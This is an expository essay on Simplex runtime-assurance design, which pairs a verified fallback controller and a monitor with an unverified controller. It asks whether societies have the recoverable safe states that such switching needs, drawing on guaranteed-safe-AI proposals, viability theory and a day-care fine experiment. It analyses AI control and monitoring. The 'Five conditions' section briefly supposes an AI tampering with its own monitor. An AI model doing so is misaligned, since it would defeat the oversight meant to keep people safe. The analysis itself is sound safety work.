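# Whether social systems have the recoverable safe set that Simplex switching assumes

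## How Simplex switching works and what it assumes

Simplex is a design for running a controller that nobody has been able to verify while guaranteeing safety. It pairs that controller with a simpler, verified one and a monitor, which switches control to the simpler one before the system leaves the states from which the simpler one can keep it safe. Engineers developed the idea for physical machines such as aircraft. Recent proposals for provably safe AI apply it to AI systems that act on formal models of the world, and those models will often have to include people. The design requires a set of states from which the fallback works. An aircraft in flight has such a set, and engineers can calculate a good part of it. It is much less clear whether a society, a market or a public has one, and the answer depends on what the engineering proof assumes.

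### Two controllers and a monitor

The advanced controller normally runs the system and is capable but unverified. The fallback controller, also called the baseline, backup, safety or high-assurance controller, is verified and takes over from it. The monitor applies a test, called the switching rule, to determine when control passes from one to the other.

Lui Sha named the principle behind Simplex in the title of a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". He explains it with a sorting example in a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program always sorts a list correctly but can't prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or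 wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. This arrangement doesn't depend on how the fast program works, and Sha remarks that a human could take its place.

Control is harder than sorting because a command, unlike a badly sorted list, cannot be discarded once an aircraft has responded to it, and often nobody can tell beforehand whether the command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state that the command would lead to. The command goes ahead if the simple controller could still stabilise the system from that state, even if the command is incorrect.

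Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years at the time of his paper. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller is stable. The 747 laws count as "simple" largely because engineers have used them for so long and understand them so well.

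The advanced controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, which takes over from the pilot when a crash is imminent. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre that every pilot knows, rolling the wings level and pulling up. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

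### Admissible, recoverable and switching states

A state describes the system at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. A state is admissible if it meets every safety constraint at that moment, but the system may still violate one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent the crash.

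Safety over time needs a stronger notion. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, define the recoverable states as a subset of the admissible ones, such that the fallback, starting from any of them, keeps every later state within the same subset. The definition also has a compact form. Write A for the admissible set, and φ(t; x) for the state that the system reaches if it starts at x and the fallback runs for a time t. The recoverable set is then

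R = { x : φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }.

If outside disturbances can push the system about, the condition has to hold for every disturbance that the model allows.

The recoverable set depends on the particular fallback. Better brakes enlarge it, and without a fallback it is undefined. The viability kernel, the largest set that any available policy could keep safe, may extend further. The definition also sets no time limit, because, as *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) explains, in general nobody can say in advance how long the fallback will need to overcome the system's momentum towards unsafe states. Momentum here includes more than physical motion, and the point applies to a bank run or a rumour at least as well as to a car.

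A state is a switching state if the advanced controller could take the system out of the recoverable set within the next decision period, the interval between two checks by the monitor. Switching states are still recoverable, so control passes to the fallback while it can still keep the system safe, and often while nothing looks wrong.

### The safety proof

At each check, Yang and colleagues' rule uses the current state and the advanced controller's latest command to compute every state the system could pass through in the coming period and every state it could end in. The advanced controller keeps control only if every state along the way is admissible and every possible end state is recoverable. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once. Both tests are necessary because the system can leave the admissible set and return to it between two checks.

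The proof that the system never enters an inadmissible state is by induction on the checks. The system starts in a recoverable state. Assume that it is in a recoverable state at some later check. If both tests pass, the system stays admissible until the next check and is recoverable then, so the assumption carries forward. If either test fails, the fallback takes over and, because the state is recoverable by assumption, keeps the system admissible from then on.

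The argument assumes nothing about the advanced controller except the range of things it could do to the system in one period, so the conclusion holds even if the controller is badly designed or hostile. This is why the design appeals to people who worry about AI systems they can't inspect. They must instead trust the fallback, the monitor and the model that engineers used to calculate the recoverable set.

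Many versions also hand control back. In the distributed design of Mehmood and colleagues, the test for handing control back is stricter than the test for the original handover. The system must be far enough inside the recoverable set that no new handover can be needed for several periods. Without the stricter test, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

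### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 m/s, and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² until it stops. A car at speed v braking at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so this car needs 400/10 = 40 m. The recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance in which the car is at least v²/10 from the wall.

A monitor that waited for the 40 m mark would act too late. Suppose it checks every half second, and that between checks the advanced controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In one period the car could then cover

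20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

and be moving at 21 m/s at the end of it. From 21 m/s, braking takes 441/10 = 44.1 m. The switch must therefore come at 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m. At a check made any closer to the wall, the fallback has to take over, even though the car could at that moment stop with more than 14 m to spare.

Those 14.35 m allow for whatever the advanced controller might do in the half second between checks. If the monitor checked every tenth of a second, the switching distance would fall to 42.81 m, and if it checked every second, the distance would rise to 69.4 m. Yang and colleagues point out that the distance can also be shorter if the monitor has access to the controller's command. If the command shows that the advanced controller will hold its speed for the next half second, 50 m is enough.

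Designers can't just add more margin, because people react to interventions they consider needless. The developers of Auto GCAS drew on a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground and started the recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. Based on this study, they counted an intervention as nuisance-free if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery was possible. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false activation.

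### Finding the recoverable set

Engineers can calculate the car's whole recoverable set with school physics. For most systems, they can prove only part of the set recoverable, and they have three main methods for doing so.

The oldest method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path the system takes under the fallback, as energy does in a pendulum with friction. Once the quantity is below some level it stays below, so the system can't leave the region that the level encloses. For linear systems the region is an ellipsoid, which software can find with little computation. A barrier certificate is a related function that is positive at every inadmissible state, is zero or negative at every starting state, and never increases along a path while the fallback runs, so the system can never become inadmissible. The remaining method, reachability analysis, computes all the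 states the system could reach, always erring towards too many. It works for a wide range of nonlinear systems, but the computation required tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables, and over an unlimited horizon the accumulated error often keeps the analysis from settling on an answer.

Yang and colleagues combine two of these methods. They use barrier certificates for the recoverable set, which involves an unlimited future, and reachability for the single period ahead. They cite a system with ten state variables as a large application of the optimisation method behind their certificates. For reachability computed during operation, the largest system they mention had thirty. Tools have improved since, but modelling a national economy would be a far larger problem.

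Engineers can also avoid mapping the full set by identifying a small set of states that is certainly safe, such as a car at rest, an aircraft in a holding circle or a spacecraft in a stable orbit. While the system runs, the monitor simulates the fallback from the state that the next command would produce. If the simulated path stays admissible and ends in the small safe set, the monitor allows the command. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method is more sensitive to noise and model errors when the simulated path is longer.

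*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that anyone verify the fallback in advance. The monitor always stores one sequence of commands that it has already checked and that keeps the system admissible forever, with the last command repeated. At each step, the unverified fallback proposes a new sequence that begins with the advanced controller's command. If the new sequence passes the check, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the system follows the stored sequence. Safety again follows by induction, provided the system starts with one such sequence. The paper tests the design on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft that must cross a circle without colliding. With neural networks alone in control, two of the fifteen aircraft collided; with the runtime checks,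 all of them kept 1,500 feet apart. The checks still depend on a model, because every simulated path comes from a description of how the system behaves, and the paper explicitly assumes that this description is accurate.

Work from the past two years mostly accepts the proof and focuses on its assumptions. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) note that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule, which they call very strong assumptions. Their method starts from a small region proven safe. When the advanced controller tries to leave it, the fallback takes control, and the software tries to prove that the fallback would also have kept the system safe in the new states. If the proof succeeds, the region grows and the same command is allowed next time. If it fails, the software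 looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into the known region.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) surveys current switching rules and concludes that any safe rule is limited by how well engineers can characterise the recoverable set. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the pairing to perception, where a learned component and a verifiable one together identify what is around the vehicle. This matters because a monitor that misreads the state will apply even a perfect switching rule to the wrong situation.

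### Five conditions

Sha lists three requirements for the architecture, all of which concern the computer: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run in time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults that the designers have planned for. An AI system able to tamper with its own monitor would violate the first requirement, whatever the state of the world outside. The induction also depends on conditions about the controlled system and its surroundings, and these become doubtful when the system consists of people.

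1. There is an agreed admissible set. The proof takes the safety constraints as given and can't supply them. With a wall nobody disputes them, but even in engineering the matter is not always so plain. The requirements for Auto GCAS came in a fixed order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues admit that it may seem odd for a collision avoidance system to put collisions last, and report that the order was critical to the system's acceptance.

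2. The model of the system is valid within known bounds. Models are never exact, and the proof can absorb error of a known size. If the brakes deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², engineers calculate with 4 and move the switch out to about 65.4 m. An error that nobody has allowed for is another matter. Suppose engineers rely on 5 m/s², the road is wet, and the brakes deliver 4. A car that was just far enough away at the last check, and then accelerated for one period, will hit the wall at more than 9 m/s although every component did what its designers intended.

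3. The fallback works from here on. It has to be available at the moment of the switch and to go on working indefinitely afterwards. A stationary car can stay where it is. Other fallbacks are safe only in some circumstances: Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly.

4. The monitor observes the state in time. If its distance reading is 0.2 seconds old, a car at 20 m/s is 4 m closer to the wall than the reading indicates. In the worst case of the example it ends the next period with 40.1 m of road and needs 44.1 m. Some designs include a separate check for failed or stale sensors, so that the system does not act on false information.

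5. The dynamics do not depend on the switching rule. The wall stays where it is whether the monitor steps in at 54 m or at 70 m, and its position does not change when somebody publishes the figure.

Engineers seldom need to state the fifth condition because brakes and water tanks satisfy it automatically. It starts to need stating where several decision-makers share one space. Mehmood and colleagues prove a guarantee for groups of robots that holds if every robot runs the scheme, with each pair sharing the responsibility for keeping apart equally. A driver who cuts in front of an automated car because it is sure to brake has not agreed to share responsibility in this way. To cover that driver, engineers would have to include the driver's knowledge of the rule in the model, and each change to the rule could then change the model.

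### The backup in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't establish that a powerful AI system is safe. It proposes building such systems around a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

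The qualification "relative to the model" matters a great deal, as the authors recognise. They suggest that operators monitor the system in use for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disable the AI if such signs appear. Where disabling the AI would itself be dangerous, as when it controls a moving car, they ask for a trustworthy backup, suited to the domain, that can bring the system to a safe state. In their more specific example of an automated vehicle, monitors check whether the assumptions about the operating environment still hold, and if not, the vehicle takes backup action before a problem occurs. The backup has to satisfy a smaller core of safety rules and comes with a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. There may be several levels of backup. The authors also mention that operators could approve an AI system for a limited period only.

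The guaranteed-safe proposal uses Simplex with a different trigger. In the induction, the monitor tracks the state and relies on the model. In the proposal, the alarm may sound because the model has failed, and engineers who calculated the recoverable set from that model can then no longer be sure where the set's edge lies. Giving the vehicle's backup weaker assumptions is a sensible response as long as those assumptions still hold. They do for a car, because a wrong prediction about other road users doesn't change friction or mass.

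*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper and does not show that every domain it lists has a safe state to go to. Its examples range from translating computer code to a "climate agent" that would devise geoengineering measures. For the climate agent, it sketches a specification and a world model but no backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) covers only vehicles, drones and robots. It also uses Simplex as the layer that acts during operation, and it warns against treating symbolic world models as unquestionable ground truth.

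### Models of people

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that the world model will often have to cover human behaviour. A verified social model is a formal model of how people respond, under which an AI system's actions have been proved safe. Suppose a city lets an AI system set road tolls by the hour. For each toll, the social model gives a range for the number of drivers who will change route or stay at home. The specification requires that the queue on the road to the hospital never exceed five minutes. The verifier proves that the permitted tolls keep the queue within that limit for every response in the range. Even a flawless proof covers only the drivers in the model. Real drivers learn when the tolls fall, swap tips, move house or organise a protest. The model's builders fitted it to behaviour from before the system began to act, and the system's own actions also change behaviour.

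The same paper gives an example of this. If a test vehicle covers a million miles safely, one may infer a failure rate, but that inference could stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around automated vehicles as they get used to them. The paper uses the example against safety claims based on testing, but it applies equally to a proof whose world model includes only drivers who have not yet got used to automated vehicles.

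The most general reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is correct, and it helps when something goes wrong, but it does not make the assumptions true. A more technical reply is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent, so long runs need very accurate models. The bound on ε must also hold for the whole run, which is hard to guarantee when people are adapting to the system.

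Their best reply is that the model can list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them. This protects against unexpected behaviour within the set, just as calculating with the weakest plausible brakes protects the car. But it also leaves the advanced controller less room, as allowing for brakes of 4 m/s² did when it pushed the switching point out from 54 m to 65 m. A model that allows for nearly everything a population might do could leave no recoverable states. A narrower model needs evidence that people will stay within its limits, and that evidence comes from a time when they had less reason to go beyond those limits.

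## What a recoverable set would mean for a society

In Simplex, the recoverable set is defined for one particular fallback. Nobody has yet designed a fallback for a whole society, so it makes sense to ask first from which states at least one policy could keep the society within its limits. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Jean-Pierre Aubin, studies this question. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin objects to the belief that mathematics can help "soft sciences" such as economics only by making predictions, whether exact or probabilistic. Viability theory requires a description of the moves open to a system at each moment, but no forecast of which move it will make.

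### Viability kernels and capture basins

Let x be the state and u the control, and let the state change according to ẋ = f(x, u), where a policy picks u at each moment from the available controls. A again stands for the admissible set. The two central definitions, as Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) give them in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, are then

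Viab(A) = { x in A : some policy keeps the state in A for every t ≥ 0 }

Capt(Z) = { x : some policy brings the state into Z in finite time }.

Viab(A) is the viability kernel of A, and Capt(Z) is the capture basin of a target set Z. Capt_A(Z) is the capture basin when the path to Z must stay inside A.

The kernel has no time limit, for the same reason that the recoverable set has none. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model in which economic activity above a critical level slowly builds up waste. The waste takes some time to reach its limit, so a test that ends sooner would pass a level of activity that will eventually break the limit. The paper's definition of the planet's carrying capacity therefore also requires the system to be in the viability kernel at the end of the test period.

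Economists have used viability theory as an alternative to looking for the best policy. Karacaoglu, Krawczyk and King (2019) argue in *Viability Theory for Policy Formulation* that the tasks of public policy are to enlarge the kernel and to keep the system inside it when shocks come. They note that central banks with an inflation target often leave interest rates unchanged for as long as they can. An earlier article, *A viability approach to the coupling of climate and economic systems* (2010), states this approach as a rule, which holds the controls constant until viability is at stake and then changes them as slowly as possible. This is close to a Simplex switching rule, with the status quo in place of the advanced controller.

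The word "some" in the definition of the kernel needs care when the system consists of people. In a car, u is the position of the pedals, which the controller sets. The state of an economy also depends on the decisions of millions of people. If a modeller counts those decisions among the available controls, a state will count as viable merely because everybody could behave well from then on. A safety guarantee needs a policy that works for every response people might make, and the set of states with such a policy is generally smaller.

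### Shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, add a default course to this picture, the path the system takes when nobody steers it. They imagine humanity in a small boat on a river. Sunny water is admissible and dark water is not, the current is the default course, and rowing is management. The names of their regions come from this image. In the notation above, with Viab₀ for the kernel when the default course is the only option, the main regions are:

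| Region | Formal definition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter, S | Viab₀(A) | The system stays admissible for ever if nobody steers it. |
| Glade, G | Capt_A(S) − S | Steering can bring the system into the shelter without leaving the admissible set. |
| Lake, L | (Viab(A) ∩ Capt(S)) − S − G | Steering can keep the system admissible for ever, or bring it into the shelter, but the way there leads through inadmissible states. |
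| Backwater, W | Viab(A) − Capt(S) | Steering can keep the system admissible for ever, but no policy leads to the shelter. |

Together the four regions make up the viability kernel. These definitions come from Kittel and colleagues, who simplified the original ones to compute the regions with an established algorithm from viability theory. The 2016 paper also requires that a small enough disturbance cannot push the system out of a region or put its target out of reach.

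Doing nothing is itself a controller, so the shelter is the recoverable set of the fallback that does nothing. Every other fallback has its own recoverable set R, and R always lies inside the viability kernel, because a fallback that works shows that a working policy exists. R also contains the shelter, provided the fallback stops intervening once the system gets there. (A fallback that went on meddling could drive the system out of a state that was safe when left alone.) With that proviso,

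S ⊆ R ⊆ Viab(A).

A shelter needs no controller, a recoverable set needs one verified controller that somebody can put in charge, and a viability kernel needs only that a suitable policy exists, even if nobody knows what it is.

The regions also differ in how long a fallback has to work. A moving car that can still brake in time is in a glade, and a car at rest is in a shelter, so the brakes only have to work until the car stops. In a backwater the fallback has to work for ever, so the institution running it has to last for ever too. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world" in which people have changed the ecosystem so much that it can no longer sustain itself, and now control nature down to the smallest detail.

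Managers face a harder choice in what the paper calls the lake dilemma, where they must choose between staying admissible without interruption and being safe eventually. In another of the paper's models, two types of plant compete for a field, each changing the soil in its own favour, and the constraint is that together they cover more than 65 per cent of the land. Under normal harvesting, a field dominated by the less productive type settles at 52 per cent cover, which is inadmissible. A harvest quota holds cover at about 79 per cent while it lasts. Managers could instead protect the more productive type, which settles at about 79 per cent under normal harvesting, but total cover falls below the limit during the changeover.

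A glade dilemma arises when the glade is more attractive than the shelter, so people are tempted to stay where they depend on steering. The paper's other dilemmas concern moves to somewhere better. In a port dilemma, the move permanently closes off options. In a harbour dilemma, it leads through inadmissible states, and in a dock dilemma, it means temporarily leaving the shelter. The paper applies the scheme to solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. According to the paper, geoengineering could put the Earth in a glade or a lake, where an interruption caused by a political crisis or technical failure would bring very rapid and catastrophic climate change.

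Kittel and colleagues locate the present world on such a map. Their model has three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and accumulated knowledge about renewable energy. A state is admissible if excess carbon is below 345 gigatonnes and output is above 40 trillion dollars a year. They put the world at 240 gigatonnes and 70 trillion dollars, which is in a lake with a deadline. Policy can speed up the move to renewables and reach the shelter, but only by exceeding the carbon limit for a while, or it can hold down growth forever and stay within both limits. The result is weak evidence about the real world's position, because Kittel and colleagues describe some of their parameter values as very coarse guesses. But it shows that a society in a model can be in the viability kernel and still have no route to the shelter that stays within the limits.

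### A dirty and a clean technology

The model in the 2016 paper that most resembles a Simplex problem is purely economic. Producers can make a good, such as electricity, with a dirty technology (1) or a clean one (2). Let y₁ and y₂ be the current output of each, and x₁ and x₂ the total that each has produced so far, so that ẋᵢ = yᵢ. Costs fall with experience:

Cᵢ = γᵢ yᵢ^(1+σ) / ((1+σ) xᵢ^α).

Here γᵢ is a cost factor, σ determines how steeply costs rise with output, and α determines how fast producers learn. Demand is D = D₀ − δp, which falls as the price p rises, and producers meet all of it. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost of producing one more unit, so p = γᵢ yᵢ^σ / xᵢ^α. The authors choose D₀ = δ = 1, σ = 1/5 and α = 1/2. Without any policy, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.

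Since both technologies sell at the same price, these equations imply

y₂/y₁ = (γ₁/γ₂)⁵ (x₂/x₁)^(5/2).

When the cost factors are equal, the technology that is ahead increases its lead. If x₁ is greater than x₂, clean output falls toward zero and dirty output approaches 1, which is all of demand.

The available policy is a subsidy that halves γ₂. At any given level of experience, this multiplies the ratio of clean to dirty output by 2⁵ = 32. The clean technology then catches up whenever 32(x₂/x₁)^(5/2) > x₂/x₁, which means x₂/x₁ > 2^(−10/3), or about 0.099. The subsidy can therefore rescue a clean technology that has at least about a tenth of its rival's experience. If it has less, the dirty technology takes over the market even with the subsidy.

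The constraint is a cap on dirty output, translated into a region of x₁ and x₂ using the unsubsidised prices. For any cap from one half up to 1, the shelter is the set of states in which x₂ is greater than x₁. Suppose the cap is 0.9 and a society starts with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 2. Its dirty output is 0.69, well under the cap. If the subsidy starts at once, the clean technology catches up when x₁ has reached about 13, and soon afterwards the government can end the subsidy permanently, so the starting point is in a glade.

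If the government waits, x₂/x₁ drops below 0.099 when x₁ reaches about 21. Dirty output is then 0.79, still clearly within the cap, which it does not reach until x₁ is about 96. A monitor that checked only the cap would trigger the subsidy far too late for it to work. Heitzig and colleagues call the states in between an abyss, where the limits still hold but no available policy can prevent the system from ending up outside them permanently. In some other states, dirty output already exceeds the cap but the ratio is still above 0.099. From these, the subsidy still leads to the shelter after a period of violation, but only if it starts before the ratio falls below that threshold.

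A model of an economy can have a shelter, a recoverable set with a sharp edge, and a fallback needed only for a limited time. In the model, these features depend on a very reliable fallback. The government can introduce the subsidy without delay, the subsidy always halves the cost factor, and producers respond to current prices without lobbying against the policy or holding back investment until it arrives.

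### Four meanings of "no recoverable set"

Someone who says that social systems have no recoverable set may mean that the set is empty, which is the strongest version of the claim. It matters which set they mean, because the shelter can be empty when the kernel is not. In a small model of the carbon cycle, Heitzig and colleagues note that the shelter is empty if the minimum required carbon on land is above the level where the system settles by itself. The kernel can also be empty. In one setting, their version of a well-known model of Easter Island requires a population above 4,000 and a forest stock above 3,000. Neither of the alternative harvest rates they try there can keep the island within these limits. With one of them, rulers can at best move the island in and out of the admissible set indefinitely.

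One fallback that provably works from one starting state is enough to show that a recoverable set exists. Showing that the kernel is empty is harder because it requires ruling out every policy, and past failures are evidence only against the policies that people tried. A long run of success doesn't prove that a state is recoverable either, as the slow build-up of waste in the closed life-support model shows.

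A more modest claim is that the set exists but nobody can compute it. The standard method lays a grid over the states, and with 100 values for each variable, three variables give a million grid points and ten give 10²⁰. The method also tends to overestimate the set. Kittel and colleagues point out that their algorithm approaches the kernel from outside and generally includes some states that do not belong to it. That may be tolerable on a map of policy options, but a monitor relying on it could classify an unrecoverable state as safe. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) gives the same warning about grid methods in general and offers a method whose estimate of the safe states errs on the small side at any grid resolution.

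Neural networks can replace the grid, and *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) shows how to attach a proven error bound to the result. But the problem is not solved, because the safety theorem in *ConDR* (2026) applies to the exact solution of an equation that the method can only approximate, and *Contract2Reach* (2026) still describes a gap between neural methods that scale and methods that are reliable without much tuning. A proven inner estimate of the recoverable set for a social model that specialists accept as realistic would count against the claim. The estimate would not have to cover the whole set, since Simplex can work with any part of it that the fallback never leaves. However, better algorithms would not correct a model whose equations are wrong.

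The set may also exist but move. In the technology model, its edge lies at x₂/x₁ = γ₂^(10/3). If a budget crisis means that the government can cut the clean technology's cost factor by only a quarter, the edge rises from 0.099 to 0.38, and the society with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 2 falls outside the set even though its industry has not changed. Kittel and colleagues find a similar effect in their climate model, where the backwater exists only while policy can hold basic economic growth below about 2.95 per cent a year.

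The mathematics can handle a moving set if the law of its movement is known. Heitzig and colleagues treat a changing parameter, or time itself, as one more state variable, which turns the moving set into a fixed set in a larger space. Drift that follows no known law is harder to handle. Repeated estimates of the same edge would show how fast it moves, and that speed could be compared with the time the fallback needs. An edge that moves by at most a known amount each year calls for a wider margin, as weak brakes do. Heitzig and colleagues also suggest tracking the size of the shelter as an early warning that it is about to disappear.

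Finally, whether the set exists may depend on which states count as admissible, and people disagree about that. In the plant model, lowering the required cover from 65 to 45 per cent turns the lake into a second shelter. The plants and the soil behave as before, but a field that needed a permanent quota now needs no management. *Viability theory to formalize resilience and vulnerability* makes the general point that thresholds do not change a system's dynamics but rule out some otherwise stable states as undesirable, for example because they are economically unacceptable.

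Computing the set under each side's limits and comparing the results can show how much such a disagreement matters. For a single fallback, the states from which it satisfies both sides are exactly the overlap of the two recoverable sets. If that overlap is large, the dispute makes little practical difference to Simplex. If it is empty, engineering cannot give that fallback a recoverable set that both sides accept. The overlap of two viability kernels does not have the same meaning, because a state may lie in both kernels when one policy satisfies the first side and a different policy satisfies the second, but no policy satisfies both.

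### Models with two or three variables

All these results come from very small models. Heitzig and colleagues say they chose their examples "not for their realism but for their simplicity", and they leave realistic models of the Earth system to future studies because the numerical methods are not yet good enough. A year later, Kittel and colleagues automated the analysis for three variables and again called for a more complex model and better algorithms. The policy models of Karacaoglu and colleagues are of a similar size. Small models can show that social recoverable sets are possible and that people may be unable to see the edges of these sets in the quantities they watch, but they cannot show that a particular country has such a set.

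Recent applications have not closed this gap. *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (2025) uses machine learning to find policies that respect both ecological ceilings and social minimums, but it covers two simple examples and leaves a larger economic model as the next step. *Improving forest decision-making through complex system representation* (2025), a review of forest planning, considers viability theory promising but lists the number of variables and tractability among the common challenges. In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) divide the states of a system according to whether its members survive. This resembles the 2016 classification, but they work with organisms and collectives.

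Another simplification is the single boat with a single crew. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024), which trains AI agents to steer the climate model of Kittel and colleagues, acknowledges that one agent makes all the decisions in it. *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2025) considers several players who exploit a shared system and lose all future gains if it leaves the viable region. The paper argues that rational players will keep the system viable out of self-interest. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that they can tell where the region ends. In the technology model, a society that looked only at its dirty output would see it rise smoothly through 0.79, the point at which the subsidy stops being enough, without any sign of the change.

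## Irreversible effects

In the technology model, producers gain experience and never lose it, so the clean industry does not return to where it began when the subsidy ends. This is useful there because the government can stop paying. In other cases, the same irreversibility is a problem for Simplex. Withdrawing an intervention in a society often fails to restore the earlier state, so the situation that an AI system's policy created may remain after a monitor stops the policy.

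### Revocable decisions and reversible effects

A decision is revocable if someone can withdraw it, and its effects are reversible if withdrawing it restores the earlier state. A city can cancel a road toll overnight, but the families who moved because of the toll don't move back, and the shop that closed after losing its customers stays closed. An operator's power to disable an AI system makes the system's policies revocable but doesn't determine whether their effects are reversible.

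Revocability and reversibility both come in degrees. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's "functional performance". His scale runs from flexibility through rigidity and preclusion to absolute irreversibility. He considers how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and how well something else can replace what was lost. The cost of revoking an action changes over time. For example, a government can cancel a motorway cheaply while it is only planned, but not once it is half built. Whether a replacement is adequate depends on what people value. If a market hall burns down, a new hall may satisfy traders who need stalls, but it can't replace the old building for neighbours who loved it.

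Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working, then identifies two narrower meanings. In economics, a step is irreversible if it removes options that a decision-maker might want later, when more is known. In environmental ethics, the loss of a species is irreversible because the species was unique and no amount of money or other goods is equivalent to it. Sunstein uses the loss of a wisdom tooth to show that permanence alone is not enough for concern. His later article, *Irreversibility* (2010), keeps the distinction and extends the discussion to public health and medicine.

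Researchers often mix the question of whether a change can be undone with the question of whether it is bad. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed the environmental literature and found that both terms are used normatively as well as descriptively. Simplex requires keeping the two questions separate, with the model used to determine whether anyone can undo a change and the people who define the admissible states deciding whether it is bad.

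### A fine for late parents

In the best-known experiment on this subject, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied late pick-ups by parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when a parent was late. The contract mentioned no penalty. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for delays of ten minutes or more, while the other four served as controls. The six centres withdrew the fine at the start of week 17.

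The published weekly counts give these averages per centre:

| Late pick-ups per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–8, fine in force | Weeks 9–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Over the twelve weeks of the fine, the six centres averaged 16.4 late pick-ups a week, twice as many as before. The number did not fall when the fine ended. Weekly late pick-ups in the last four weeks did not differ significantly from those in the eight weeks before.

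Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Parents may at first have feared something worse than a fine, such as the exclusion of their child, and then concluded from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have seen the teacher's patience as a favour not to be abused, and later as a service they could buy. The second explanation needs an extra norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to account for the lateness after the fine was cancelled. On either account, cancelling the fine leaves the cause of the lateness in place, because parents retain what they learned or came to believe while the fine was in force.

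The study is small, and four weeks without a fine is too short a period to show that lateness would never have fallen. The way the fine ended may also have affected lateness. Principals told parents who asked that the fine had been a trial and that the results were being evaluated, so some parents may have expected it to return.

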